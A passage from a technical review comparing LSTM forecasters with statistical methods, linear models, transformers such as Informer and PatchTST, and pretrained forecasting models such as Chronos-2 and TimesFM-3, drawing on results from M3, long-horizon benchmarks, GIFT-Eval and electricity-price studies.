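Makridakis and several colleagues used the same 1,045 series again to test global networks in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods* (2022). They trained 50 versions each of a feed-forward network, a transformer, DeepAR and WaveNet, a convolutional network originally designed for audio. The main benchmark was the median of the ARIMA and ETS forecasts. The table gives the sMAPE at different horizons for the median forecast of the 50 DeepAR models and for the median forecast of all 200 networks.

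| Months ahead | ARIMA and ETS combined | DeepAR | All 200 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.91% | 8.05% | 8.55% |
| 6 | 9.45% | 9.78% | 8.87% |
| 12 | 10.73% | 10.91% | 10.06% |
| 18 | 15.07% | 15.16% | 13.81% |
| Average of months 1 to 18 | 10.97% | 11.25% | 10.41% |

The 200 networks together were 8% worse than the statistical combination one month ahead, but better from the fourth month on. DeepAR alone was slightly worse on average. Its recurrent cells were either LSTMs or GRUs, whichever did better in tuning, so even this result is not purely about LSTMs.

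The researchers suggest that the training objective explains the effect of the horizon. ARIMA and ETS are fitted to minimise the one-step error, while networks can be trained to forecast the whole horizon. To test this, the researchers fitted Holt's method (exponential smoothing with a trend) in two ways. Minimising the one-step error gave better short-term forecasts, while minimising the average error over 18 steps gave better long-term ones. DeepAR trains on one-step forecasts and did well in the first month, which fits this explanation. WaveNet also forecasts one step at a time, but its first-month error was 10.06%, so the objective can't be the only reason.

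The extra accuracy took far more computing time. Training the 200 networks and forecasting with them took more than 14 days, compared with 78 minutes for ARIMA and ETS. Tuning took another 7,289 hours. About 75 networks would have been almost as accurate as 200, with roughly a third of the computation.

On all 3,003 M3 series, DeepAR beat the statistical combination of ARIMA and ETS, with an sMAPE of 12.71% against 13.04%. Another statistical method matched DeepAR exactly, so DeepAR did not beat statistical methods in general. It also beat the combination when the researchers repeated the test with a second forecast origin. Some of this lead may come from leakage between series that end at different dates, but the study did not measure this.

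DeepAR's advantage over the statistical combination was largest on the yearly series, although they are the shortest. Its error was 6.5% lower on yearly data, 5.3% lower on quarterly data and 1.4% lower on monthly data. Series length therefore matters much less when one network learns from hundreds of series. Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022), in *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods*, dispute the usual division into statistical and machine-learning methods. For these studies, whether a model is local or global explains the results better than that division does.

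### When does each finding hold?

For a single series with fewer than about 130 values and no useful covariates, ETS or ARIMA is the better choice, especially for forecasts one step ahead. The 2018 M3 study tested this setting, and its evidence against LSTMs there is convincing. On a single series of several hundred values or more, machine learning becomes more competitive, but there is still little evidence for LSTMs in particular.

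With hundreds or thousands of related series, a global LSTM can match or beat the standard statistical methods even if each series is short. Networks are most likely to beat those methods when forecasting several steps ahead, particularly if the forecaster has enough computing power to average many networks. For forecasts one month ahead, the M3 results give little reason to use the extra computing.

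Covariates could favour either side, depending on how they affect the series. The 2025 review *Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting* notes that forecasting competitions have not systematically tested the influence of covariates. An LSTM can learn, for example, that a price cut raises sales more before a holiday than after it. ARIMA can also include prices and holidays as linear effects, and a forecaster can add their interaction by hand. If a study gives the covariates only to the LSTM, its results cannot show whether any advantage comes from the covariates or the network.

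## How do LSTMs compare with transformers and linear models trained on the same data?

A transformer uses attention to relate each position in a sequence directly to the others, rather than passing a state from one step to the next. Researchers therefore expected it to beat LSTMs on long inputs and distant horizons, and the first large comparisons seemed to confirm this. A single linear layer later beat the transformers as well, which raised the question of why LSTMs had lost in the earlier comparisons.

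### A direct path to every past step

An attention layer computes three vectors for each position $i$: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query with the keys of all positions, converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_l e^{\,q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}}},$$

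where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Suppose a load forecaster looks back over 168 hours, and the score $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$ is 6 for the same hour last week and 0 for the other 167 hours. The week-old hour then gets a weight of $e^6/(e^6+167)$, or 71%. Its value reaches the output in one step, with no series of forget gates to weaken it on the way.

With an input of 720 hourly values, or 30 days, the two designs differ as follows.

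| | LSTM layer | Attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from the oldest value to the last position | 719 | 1 |
| Calculations that must run one after another | 720 | 1 |
| Pairs of positions to compare | None | 518,400 |
| Effect of doubling the input | Twice the work | Four times as many pairs |

If an LSTM's forget gate stayed at 0.99, only 0.07% of the oldest value would remain in the cell after 719 steps. A transformer's attention layer avoids this loss and can process all positions in parallel during training, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the input length.

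Attention also doesn't account for the order of its inputs, because a weighted average does not depend on the order of its terms. Transformers therefore add position information to each input. An LSTM doesn't need this because it processes the values in sequence.

### Informer and its LSTM baseline

*Informer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reduces the computation needed for attention by computing full attention only for the queries that seem likely to single out a few positions. The other queries receive a plain average. Informer also halves the sequence length between layers and forecasts the whole horizon at once.

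The tests used data on electricity consumption, weather, and the temperatures and loads of electrical transformers (the ETT datasets), with horizons of up to 960 steps. Most long-horizon studies report mean squared error on standardised data, where always forecasting the training mean gives an error of about 1 if the test period resembles the training period.

The main recurrent baseline, LSTMa, was an LSTM with an attention mechanism from machine translation. When forecasting a single variable, Informer's error was 27% lower than LSTMa's at 168 steps, 52% lower at 336 and 60% lower at 720. Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the shorter path through attention.

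The recurrent baselines also fed their own forecasts back in, while Informer did not. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of Informer with a recursive decoder on one ETT series. At 336 steps its error was about the same as with the direct decoder (0.201 against 0.207), but at 480 steps it was twice as high (0.392 against 0.198). Feeding forecasts back can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between Informer and LSTMa, even when the attention mechanism stays the same.

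DeepAR, another LSTM, did better than LSTMa. On electricity consumption, it had lower error than Informer at horizons of up to 336 steps (0.414 against 0.489 at 336 steps) and slightly higher error at 720 steps.

### A single linear layer

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, suspected that direct forecasting explained most of the transformers' success. They tested the simplest direct model they could build, in which each future value is a weighted sum of the last $L$ observations:

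$$\hat{x}_{T+k} = \sum_{j=1}^{L} w_{kj}\,x_{T-L+j}.$$

With 336 past values and a horizon of 720, the layer has 241,920 weights, shared by all series in a dataset. It resembles the pooled regression that Hewamalage and colleagues used as a check on their networks, but it has separate weights for each future step.

NLinear, one of two variants, subtracts the last observation from the input and adds it back to the forecast. The other, DLinear, splits the input into a moving average and a remainder and applies a linear layer to each. Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada point out in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (2026) that a moving average is itself linear, so DLinear's two layers are equivalent to a single one. The split doubles the number of weights and can affect training, but it doesn't let the model produce any forecast that a single layer couldn't. They build on *An Analysis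 of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024), where Toner and Darlow showed that several popular linear forecasters are equivalent to ordinary linear regressions.

Zeng and colleagues used nine datasets covering electricity, road traffic, weather, exchange rates, influenza and the four ETT collections. The linear models usually had errors 20 to 50% below those of FEDformer, the best of the earlier transformers. When forecasting 720 steps ahead, the linear model DLinear had an error of 0.203 on electricity, compared with 0.246 for FEDformer and 0.373 for Informer. On exchange rates, their errors were 0.643, 1.195 and 2.478 respectively. A naive forecast that repeated the last exchange rate had an error of 0.823, lower than that of either transformer.

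They also turned Informer into a linear model in stages. On ETTh1, an hourly ETT dataset, the full model's error at 96 steps was 0.865. It fell to 0.613 when linear layers replaced attention, to 0.454 when only the input embedding and a linear layer remained, and to 0.400 with the linear layer alone. Although Informer's attention requires less computation than an ordinary transformer's, Informer took 49 milliseconds per forecast, compared with 27 for an ordinary transformer with a direct output and 0.4 for DLinear.

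In the main comparison, the linear models received 336 past values and the transformers only 96. Zeng and colleagues chose these lengths because the linear models improved with longer inputs, while the transformers stayed level or got worse. When both received 96 values, the plain linear layer still beat Informer easily, but on ETTh1 it was slightly worse than FEDformer at all four horizons. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against Informer than against attention in general.

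### What happens when the inputs are shuffled

Zeng and colleagues then put the input values in random order. The table shows the average change in error across the four horizons.

| Model | Exchange rates | ETTh1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | +27.3% | +81.1% |
| FEDformer | −0.1% | +73.3% |
| Autoformer | +0.1% | +56.9% |
| Informer | −0.1% | +2.0% |

Exchange rates are close to a random walk, so the last value is the most useful one for forecasting. A transformer whose error doesn't change when the values are shuffled can't be making much use of which value came last. This is consistent with its poor result against the naive forecast.

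On ETTh1, FEDformer and Autoformer clearly used the order of their inputs. Both borrow methods from classical time-series analysis, such as separating out the trend, which make periodic patterns easier to find. Informer has no such component, and reordering its inputs hardly changed its results. Zeng and colleagues conclude that transformers in general preserve order poorly, but the ETTh1 results support this strongly only for Informer.

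*Effectively Modeling Time Series with Simple Discrete State Spaces* (2023) similarly suggests that the transformers' earlier success may have come simply from learning to forecast the entire horizon with direct connections from past to future values, for which a linear layer is enough.

### PatchTST groups time steps into patches

A single hourly value carries little information by itself, unlike a word in a sentence. Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, therefore gave a transformer short stretches of the series, called patches. Their model, PatchTST, uses patches of $P = 16$ values and starts a new one every $S = 8$ values. After padding the end of the series, the number of patches is

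$$N = \left\lfloor \frac{L-P}{S} \right\rfloor + 2.$$

An input of 336 values becomes 42 patches, and one of 720 values becomes 90. With 90 patches, attention compares 8,100 pairs instead of 518,400. On the traffic data, patching reduced the running time from 10,040 seconds to 464.

PatchTST is also a global model that forecasts each series separately, an approach called channel independence. The earlier transformers combined all series at each time step. The table shows the effect of each of the two changes separately for forecasts 96 steps ahead.

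| Model | Traffic | Electricity | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST with 336 past values | 0.367 | 0.130 | 0.152 |
| Without patches | 0.397 | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| With patches but series combined | 0.595 | 0.196 | 0.168 |
| DLinear with 336 past values | 0.410 | 0.140 | 0.176 |
| FEDformer | 0.576 | 0.186 | 0.238 |

On traffic and electricity, forecasting each series separately reduced the error by more than a third, while patching reduced it by 8% and 4%. The transformer beat DLinear on all three datasets even without patches, so separate forecasting accounts for most of the accuracy, although *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) credits patching with refuting the idea that linear models are superior to transformers. Patching mainly made long inputs practical to process.

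PatchTST's lead over DLinear was clearest on the larger datasets. On ETTh1 at 96 steps, both had an error of 0.375 with the same input length. Patches have since become common in pretrained forecasting models. Most of these models are transformers, but *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) also describes a recurrent one, TiRex.

### The same idea applied to a GRU

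A GRU that reads 720 values one at a time and then forecasts another 720 recursively takes about 1,440 sequential steps. *SegRNN* takes 16, because it reads the input as 15 segments of 48 values and produces the whole forecast in one more step. For that step, it makes 15 copies of the final state and combines each with a code for one future segment. The GRU processes all the copies in parallel, and a linear layer turns each result into 48 forecast values.

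The table shows the mean squared error at 720 steps. The figures for repeating the last value come from Zeng and colleagues. The DeepAR and ordinary GRU figures are for versions that *SegRNN* adapted for this task.

| Dataset | Last value repeated | DeepAR (LSTM) | GRU | SegRNN | PatchTST | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 1.339 | 1.075 | 1.077 | 0.434 | 0.447 | 0.472 |
| ETTh2 | 0.588 | 3.134 | 3.138 | 0.394 | 0.379 | 0.605 |
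| ETTm1 | 1.319 | 1.075 | 1.076 | 0.410 | 0.416 | 0.425 |
| ETTm2 | 0.521 | 2.588 | 2.301 | 0.330 | 0.362 | 0.397 |
| Electricity | 1.647 | 1.048 | 1.041 | 0.201 | 0.197 | 0.203 |
| Traffic | 2.811 | 1.526 | 1.524 | 0.671 | 0.432 | 0.466 |
| Weather | 0.465 | 0.571 | 0.459 | 0.310 | 0.314 | 0.323 |

Across all horizons, SegRNN's squared error was 75% lower than the GRU's and 80% lower than DeepAR's, but both baselines were weak. On ETTh2, their errors were more than five times that of repeating the last value, and on electricity their errors were about 1, roughly the same as always predicting the training mean. A forecaster would normally conclude from such results that training had failed.

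Tests that changed one part of SegRNN at a time provide better evidence. Besides the gain from longer segments, forecasting all segments in parallel was significantly more accurate than forecasting them recursively, and its advantage grew with the horizon. This supports the view that much of the LSTM's apparent disadvantage came from reading one value at a time and feeding its forecasts back in as inputs, since a GRU that did neither could compete with PatchTST.

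SegRNN had a lower squared error than PatchTST in 20 of 28 combinations of dataset and horizon. It also cut training time by an average of 78% in a comparison on three datasets. But SegRNN received 720 past values, while the published results used 512 for PatchTST and 336 for DLinear, so the small differences in the table may partly reflect input length.

Traffic was the clear exception. At 96 steps, SegRNN's squared error was 51% higher than PatchTST's, but its absolute error was 6% lower. SegRNN's developers attribute this to the limited capacity of a single GRU layer. A better explanation may be that SegRNN was trained to minimise absolute error and PatchTST to minimise squared error. Forecasting the median minimises absolute error, but for a road that is usually quiet and sometimes congested, the median is below the mean. Forecasts of the median are close most of the time and far too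 low during congestion, and squared error penalises those large misses heavily.

### The Temporal Fusion Transformer keeps an LSTM

*Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019) describes a model, usually called TFT, that combines LSTMs with attention. One LSTM reads the past, and a second reads covariates whose future values are known, such as holidays. An attention layer combines the LSTM outputs from all time steps. The LSTMs capture local patterns and encode the order of the time steps, and attention gives direct access to distant steps. Another part of the network learns how much weight to give each covariate. The model outputs a set of quantiles for the whole horizon.

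The table shows how much three other models' quantile loss for the median forecast exceeded TFT's. ConvTrans is a transformer that forecasts recursively.

| Model | Electricity | Traffic | Retail sales | Stock volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-RNN (LSTM, direct) | 40% | 23% | 7% | 7% |
| ConvTrans (transformer, recursive) | 7% | 28% | 21% | 20% |
| DeepAR (LSTM, recursive) | 36% | 69% | 62% | 28% |

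MQ-RNN, which has no attention layer, beat the recursive transformer on three of the four datasets. On retail sales and volatility, the researchers tuned every model with the same number of random search trials, which is fairer than most comparisons in this field. The recursive models were still at a disadvantage on these two datasets because they needed unknown future values of some covariates, which the researchers filled in with the last known value. On electricity and traffic, the figures for ConvTrans and DeepAR came from an earlier paper.

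The researchers also tested TFT without its LSTMs and without attention. Each change raised the loss for the 0.9 quantile by more than 6% on average, and by more than 20% on some datasets. The LSTMs were important for traffic, retail sales and volatility, but removing them improved the median forecast for electricity. The electricity data has a dominant daily cycle, so direct attention to previous days seems to have been more useful than processing neighbouring hours. The reduced models kept the settings chosen for the full model, so these tests may overstate how much each part contributes.

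### How much do the benchmarks measure architecture?

Most of the long-horizon results come from the same few datasets. Ait Yahia and colleagues examined eight of them and found a dominant daily cycle in all except the exchange-rate dataset. A model can therefore score well mainly by continuing a daily pattern.

SparseTSF, a very small linear model in the survey by Ait Yahia and colleagues, arranges 720 hourly values into 30 days of 24 hours. To forecast 8 a.m. on each of the next 30 days, it takes a weighted sum of the past 30 values for 8 a.m. It uses the same 30 × 30 weights for every hour of the day, plus 25 weights for smoothing. The total is 925, about half as many as in the update of a 20-unit LSTM. The forecaster has to supply the length of the cycle, as with the seasonal naive forecast. Ait Yahia and colleagues report that models with hundreds to tens of thousands of weights remain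 competitive with much larger ones on these benchmarks.

Procedure can also affect error as much as architecture does. On traffic data, lengthening the input of a transformer without patches from 96 to 336 values reduced its error by 23%, from 0.518 to 0.397. With 336 values, the gap between this transformer and DLinear was 3%. If a study gives its own model a longer input than it gives the competing models, the ranking may mostly reflect the difference in input length.

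A programming error also affects some published results. Some test programs process forecasts in batches and discard the last batch if it is incomplete, so models with different batch sizes are tested on different data. For example, four months of hourly data give 2,161 test windows for a horizon of 720 steps. A batch size of 32 drops the last 17 windows, while a batch size of 512 drops the last 113, or 5% of the test. Ait Yahia and colleagues checked for this bug in their audit of 16 official code repositories. They also found that reported model sizes could differ from those in the code by a factor of up to 289.

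Newer studies have started to correct these problems. *HypLTSF* (2026) keeps every test window, tries inputs of 96, 336 and 512 values for each method and reports the best result, and repeats every experiment three times. However, the 11 models it compares against include several transformers and a linear model but no LSTM or GRU, so its results don't show how recurrent networks compare.

*Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) criticises the benchmark itself. Since Informer, researchers have competed to lower average squared and absolute error on fixed datasets, at fixed horizons such as 96 and 720 steps. The paper warns that they risk treating better scores as the goal instead of as a check on forecast quality. For an electricity supplier, for example, a model that predicts the daily peak well may be more useful than one with a 1% lower average error.

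### Where a well-tuned LSTM stands

None of these studies tests a standard LSTM with the same long inputs, direct output, separate treatment of each series and tuning effort as the best transformers. SegRNN comes closest, but it uses a GRU. The results for MQ-RNN are consistent with SegRNN's, since direct output made an LSTM competitive with at least one transformer.

On periodic data, a recurrent network with segments and direct output should therefore come close to PatchTST and the linear models, but there is no good evidence that it would consistently beat them. A linear layer is the better first choice because it trains faster and has fewer settings to tune. An LSTM is more attractive when covariates interact in ways that a weighted sum of past values can't capture, as in retail, where MQ-RNN came within 7% of TFT.

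Studies in individual fields sometimes favour LSTMs more strongly. *StockBot 2.0* (2026) reports that ordinary LSTMs outperformed transformers on stock prices. However, the last price is already a very strong forecast of the next one, so the LSTMs may have done better only because their forecasts stayed closer to it.

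## Can a pretrained forecasting model replace an LSTM trained on one's own data?

An LSTM forecaster needs a training set, a search for good settings and often hours of computing. A pretrained forecasting model needs none of these from its user, because its developers have already trained it on a very large collection of series. It forecasts a new series from that series' history alone, without changing its weights. Auer, Podest and colleagues (2025) write in *TiRex* that non-experts can make such zero-shot forecasts and that they help when training data is scarce.

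On the GIFT-Eval benchmark, the best pretrained models have errors about 40% below those of DeepAR, an LSTM trained on each dataset. Studies on other data show smaller and less consistent advantages over models trained on the target data, and very few include an LSTM.

### From a large corpus to a forecast

A pretrained model is a global model trained on far more varied data than one company or field can supply. The monitoring company Datadog trained the first version of its model, Toto, on more than two trillion observations, according to Laglil and colleagues. About three quarters of these observations were Datadog's own measurements of computer systems.

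Collections of real series don't cover every pattern, so developers also generate synthetic ones. For the original Chronos model, Amazon's researchers drew random curves from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. For Chronos-2, released in October 2025, they added a generator that combines trends, seasonal cycles and irregular components, and another that produces groups of variables that influence one another over time. They used only synthetic data to teach Chronos-2 to use covariates.

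*Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) describes how one such model, Google's TimesFM-3, makes a forecast. TimesFM-3, a transformer with 330 million weights, first rescales the history and removes any strong linear trend. It then cuts the history into patches of 32 values, so 200 monthly values fill six patches and part of a seventh. Attention layers relate the patches to one another and to those of any other variables. It outputs nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, for each future step, and the median serves as the point forecast.

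Chronos-2, the recurrent model TiRex and earlier versions of TimesFM all learned by minimising the quantile loss on their training collections. Their weights stay fixed when they forecast a new series, so everything specific to that series has to come from the input. A pretrained model has to infer from this input which process generated the series, as the global network did in Butera and colleagues' simulation, but it has many more possible processes to distinguish. Developers have therefore extended the input to 8,192 values for Chronos-2 and 15,360 for TimesFM-3, or about 11 and 21 months of hourly data.

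The lead among these models changes every few months. Chronos-2 ranked first among pretrained models on GIFT-Eval in April 2026. Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August, and Jain and Sen (2026) reported that it significantly outperformed other models on major benchmarks. Two IBM Research models also led categories of GIFT-Eval when they were released, FlowState-r1.1 for point forecasts and PatchTST-FM-r1 for probabilistic ones.

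PatchTST-FM is built around a generic transformer and trained only on public data. Red Hat Research Quarterly reports that it matched or exceeded the leading specialised models on two benchmarks, GIFT-Eval and TIME. This suggests that the training data and procedure matter at least as much as a novel architecture.

### Where DeepAR stands on GIFT-Eval

GIFT-Eval covers seven fields, including energy, transport, sales and healthcare. Each of its 97 tasks combines a dataset, a sampling frequency and a horizon. Hourly electricity consumption, for example, counts as three tasks, with horizons of 48, 480 and 720 hours. The ETT data, which comes from two electrical transformers, accounts for 16 tasks, while all 48,000 monthly M4 series together count as one. The overall score therefore averages performance over a mix of tasks that may differ greatly from a user's own data.

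The other main benchmark, fev-bench, has 100 tasks, 46 of them with covariates, so it is a better guide for forecasters who know future promotions or have weather forecasts.

Chen and Wang's July 2026 snapshot of GIFT-Eval includes DeepAR. The table gives each model's quantile loss relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

| Model | Training | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | None | 1.000 |
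| Automatic ARIMA | Each series | 0.912 |
| DeepAR (LSTM) | Each dataset | 0.853 |
| DLinear | Each dataset | 0.846 |
| N-BEATS | Each dataset | 0.816 |
| Moirai-2.0 | Pretrained | 0.516 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained | 0.490 |
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 0.485 |

DeepAR's loss was 6% lower than ARIMA's and slightly higher than DLinear's. Chronos-2's loss was 43% lower than DeepAR's.

The benchmark's design may explain some of this gap. In 42 of the tasks, the horizon is 480 to 900 steps, which may disadvantage DeepAR because it forecasts recursively. The ARIMA result is also uncertain, because the benchmark's organisers substituted the seasonal naive forecast whenever a statistical method exceeded the time limit. Chen and Wang note that the result files don't show where this happened.

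The pretrained models' large lead is recent. When Salesforce introduced GIFT-Eval, PatchTST, which was trained on each dataset, ranked first and the pretrained Moirai Large ranked second. DeepAR's result is therefore a poor guide to how well the best locally trained network can perform.

### Have the models already seen the test data?

The review *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* examined 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models. Only about 6% of the datasets (roughly 24) had never appeared in any model's pretraining data. Ebrahim and colleagues cite this figure and the finding that an overlap of 0.1% can change the mean absolute percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points.

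A dataset counts as seen if it appeared in any one model's collection, so it may still be a clean test for the others. The 6% figure therefore does not mean that 94% of published tests were invalid, but researchers have very few datasets on which they can compare all the models fairly.

Training on the earlier part of a series is also different from training on its test values. Moirai-2.0's training data includes past observations from GIFT-Eval's training sets, while Chronos-2's developers excluded the test portions of the datasets that overlap. Using earlier observations gives no unfair advantage over DeepAR, which also trains on them, but it makes the benchmark less representative of a company's private sales data, none of which was in a public model's training data. The developers report no leakage of test values in their documentation for the three pretrained models in the table, but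 Chen and Wang point out that nobody has independently audited all the training data.

### How much data makes training worthwhile?

In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off*, Jerome and Simon (2026) examined how much training data a conventional method needs to catch up with a pretrained one. They compared six pretrained models from the Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama families with the seasonal naive forecast, ETS, ARIMA and boosted trees, but did not test an LSTM. They trained the conventional methods on between 2% and 100% of the available data, but let every method use the full history when forecasting.

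On 16 of the 30 datasets, the best pretrained model beat the conventional methods at every training size. On six others, a conventional method caught up using at most 5% of the data (21 to 6,324 observations). On the remaining eight, catching up took at least 20% of the data, and on two of these the pretrained model was ahead again when all the data was used. The table shows the MASE for some of the datasets when the conventional methods used all the training data.

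| Dataset | Training values | Best pretrained model | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian counts, hourly | 13,355 | 0.381 | 1.291 (boosted trees) |
| Electricity, hourly | 15,782 | 0.369 | 0.454 (seasonal naive) |
| NN5 cash withdrawals, daily | 474 | 1.697 | 1.779 (boosted trees) |
| Exchange rates, daily | 4,552 | 1.742 | 1.615 (seasonal naive) |
| Wind farms, every minute | 316,224 | 0.269 | 0.230 (ARIMA) |
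| M3, monthly | 49 | 2.061 | 0.602 (ARIMA) |

The early wins for conventional methods came mostly on smooth, persistent series, for which simple extrapolation is hard to beat. Jerome and Simon could not predict the category from a dataset's length, seasonality, noise and autocorrelation. A classifier using these features was right 40% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the most common category.

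Their one firm rule is to start with a zero-shot forecast if a seasonal series has fewer than 700 training values. Ten datasets met this condition, and conventional methods caught up with the zero-shot forecasts on half of them as the training history grew.

The study provides little evidence of when an LSTM would catch up. Jerome and Simon reduced each large collection to a single series by averaging up to 200 of its members, which removed the chance to learn across series. They also fitted ETS and ARIMA to at most the last 200 training values, just over four days of half-hourly electricity data. Earlier data could not improve those two methods, which weakens the evidence from the long datasets, where pretrained models always won. However, the pretrained models they tested are older than Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3, which may perform better.

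A user can also fine-tune a pretrained model by continuing its training on local data. Jerome and Simon tried a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. With the full training data, it reduced the best error by more than 5% on only three datasets and increased it by more than 5% on 11, with the largest increases on short series. But Laglil and colleagues found that fine-tuning consistently improved the accuracy of Chronos-2 and a small model called TTM on the GIFT-Eval data, where many datasets contain hundreds or thousands of series. The difference in the amount of data is a likely reason for the disagreement.

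### TimesFM-3 on series it cannot have seen

To rule out memorised answers, Ebrahim and colleagues generated 7,200 new series from nine known random processes. The series had 24, 48, 96 or 200 observations, and each method forecast the next 12. For each combination of process and length, they compared every method's average MASE with the best method's.

TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times the lowest error of any model. Automatic ARIMA's error reached 2.22 times the lowest on seasonal series with only two years of monthly data, because it never fitted a seasonal model to so short a history. With at least four years of data from the same process, ARIMA's error was 21 to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's, but ARIMA had an advantage because the process belonged to its own family of models and it received the season length. Other pretrained models were less reliable, with errors of up to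 2.24 times the lowest for TiRex and 2.75 times for Chronos-2.

TimesFM-3 also failed badly at a longer horizon on a process that grew along an S-shaped curve and levelled off near 200. Most of the growth was over after 200 observations, yet TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by step 48. Its MASE was 8.37, compared with 1.11 for repeating the last value.

On products with no sales in about 70% of periods, TimesFM-3 had a lower MASE than the general-purpose statistical methods. Always forecasting zero had an even lower MASE, so this result is weak evidence that TimesFM-3 forecasts such products well.

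Ebrahim and colleagues did not train an LSTM, but they included the published 2018 forecasts from Smyl's M4-winning hybrid, which contains LSTMs. They scored forecasts for the official M4 test period on 1,000 of the longer monthly series. In the table, lower scores are better, and Naive 2 scores 1.

| Method | M4 score |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees that weight standard forecasts (second in M4) | 0.831 |
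| Smyl's hybrid (first in M4) | 0.848 |
| TiRex | 0.855 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 0.868 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 |

Smyl's hybrid was 1.6% better than TimesFM-3, too small a gap to establish a winner. Getting similar accuracy without any training is still considerably more convenient for a user. TimesFM-3's documented training data excludes the monthly M4 series, although Ebrahim and colleagues could not confirm that the model was never trained on them.

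The pretrained models' advantage over statistical methods was clearer with short histories. Given only the last 24 months of each series, TiRex had a MASE of 1.03 and TimesFM-3 had 1.05, against 1.10 for the best statistical combination. With the full history, the leading methods were within 2% of one another.

The researchers also forecast 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period after TimesFM-3's documented training data ends. ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, at 0.540, and TimesFM-3 had 0.607, but the difference was not statistically significant. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average because it extended a recent movement too far, such as the interest rate cuts of 2024.

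### Electricity prices and battery profits

A pretrained model faces stronger competition in a field with specialised forecasting methods. In electricity markets, traders have forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output before they bid for the next day. In *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, Lipiecki and Weron (2026) tested nine pretrained models on hourly prices in three countries from 2021 to 2025.

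One of their two benchmarks was a regularised linear regression. The other, which they retrained every day, was a feed-forward network that outputs a probability distribution. The table gives the CRPS.

| Model | Germany | Poland | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 9.15 | 9.61 | 8.15 |
| Market-specific network | 10.70 | 10.96 | 9.30 |
| Chronos-2 | 11.80 | 10.74 | 9.46 |
| Chronos-2, synthetic pretraining only | 11.53 | 10.62 | 9.66 |
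| Market-specific regression | 12.23 | 11.44 | 10.06 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 14.26 | 12.75 | 10.54 |
| Moirai-2 | 16.20 | 13.37 | 11.33 |

TabPFN-3, the clear winner, works with tables instead of sequences. Each row contains the inputs for one past day, such as earlier prices, expected demand and fuel prices, and the electricity price that followed. The model receives these rows and the next day's inputs, then predicts that day's price. Its developers pretrained it only on synthetic tables, so it cannot have memorised any test prices.

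The weakest model, Moirai-2, cannot use covariates, and TimesFM-2.5 needs a separate regression to include them. The version of Chronos-2 pretrained only on synthetic data did about as well as the standard one. Being able to use covariates well therefore seems to matter more here than pretraining on real time series.

Lipiecki and Weron also calculated the profit from using each forecast to trade with a one-megawatt-hour battery, and found that a lower CRPS did not always lead to a higher profit. When the trader accepted any market price, forecasts from a TabPFN variant earned the most in all three countries. In Germany they earned €132,716 over five years, compared with €130,434 for the market-specific network's forecasts. With the most cautious price limits, the network's forecasts earned the most in all three, and in Spain they earned 11% more than those of the best TabPFN variant.

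This study included no LSTM either, but it describes a test by Ponyuenyong and colleagues on real-time electricity prices in Singapore. In that test, pretrained models had percentage errors up to 37.4% lower than those of ARIMA, an LSTM and a combined convolutional network and LSTM. The test covered less than half a year, some of the pretrained models had been fine-tuned, and no network designed for electricity prices was included. The result is direct evidence against the LSTMs tested, but weaker evidence about a carefully designed one.

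### One household's electricity use

Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting*, used two years of daily electricity use in one home. The data were private, so no public model could have learned from them. They fine-tuned a 500-million-weight version of TimesFM and compared it with SAMformer, a small attention-based network with about 50,000 weights, which they trained from scratch. Both models received 128 days of data and forecast the next 128. SAMformer's mean absolute error was 4.28, compared with 4.49 for TimesFM.

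Karaouli and colleagues, who did not train an LSTM, conclude that a small specialised model can beat a large pretrained one. Their zero-shot results make this less convincing. With the same input length and horizon, TiRex had an error of 3.78 without any training on the household's data, and it beat SAMformer by 12% if the test days were the same. The data is also very limited, since a single forecast and its input take up 256 of the 731 days.

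### Choosing for one's own data

A pretrained model is now a better starting point than an LSTM when the series is short or the forecaster lacks the time to train and tune a network. Training an LSTM is easier to justify when there are many related series and covariates that a pretrained model can't use well. Even then, there is little direct evidence that the LSTM would forecast better, because these studies did not compare a well-tuned global LSTM with the newest pretrained models on private data.

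Running time and licensing matter as well as accuracy. Hyndman points out in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* that a model with a small lead on a leaderboard may be the wrong choice if it takes ten times as long to run. Google allows only non-commercial use of TimesFM-3's weights, and Moirai-2 and TabPFN-3 are not free for commercial use. Lipiecki and Weron list no such restriction for Chronos-2.

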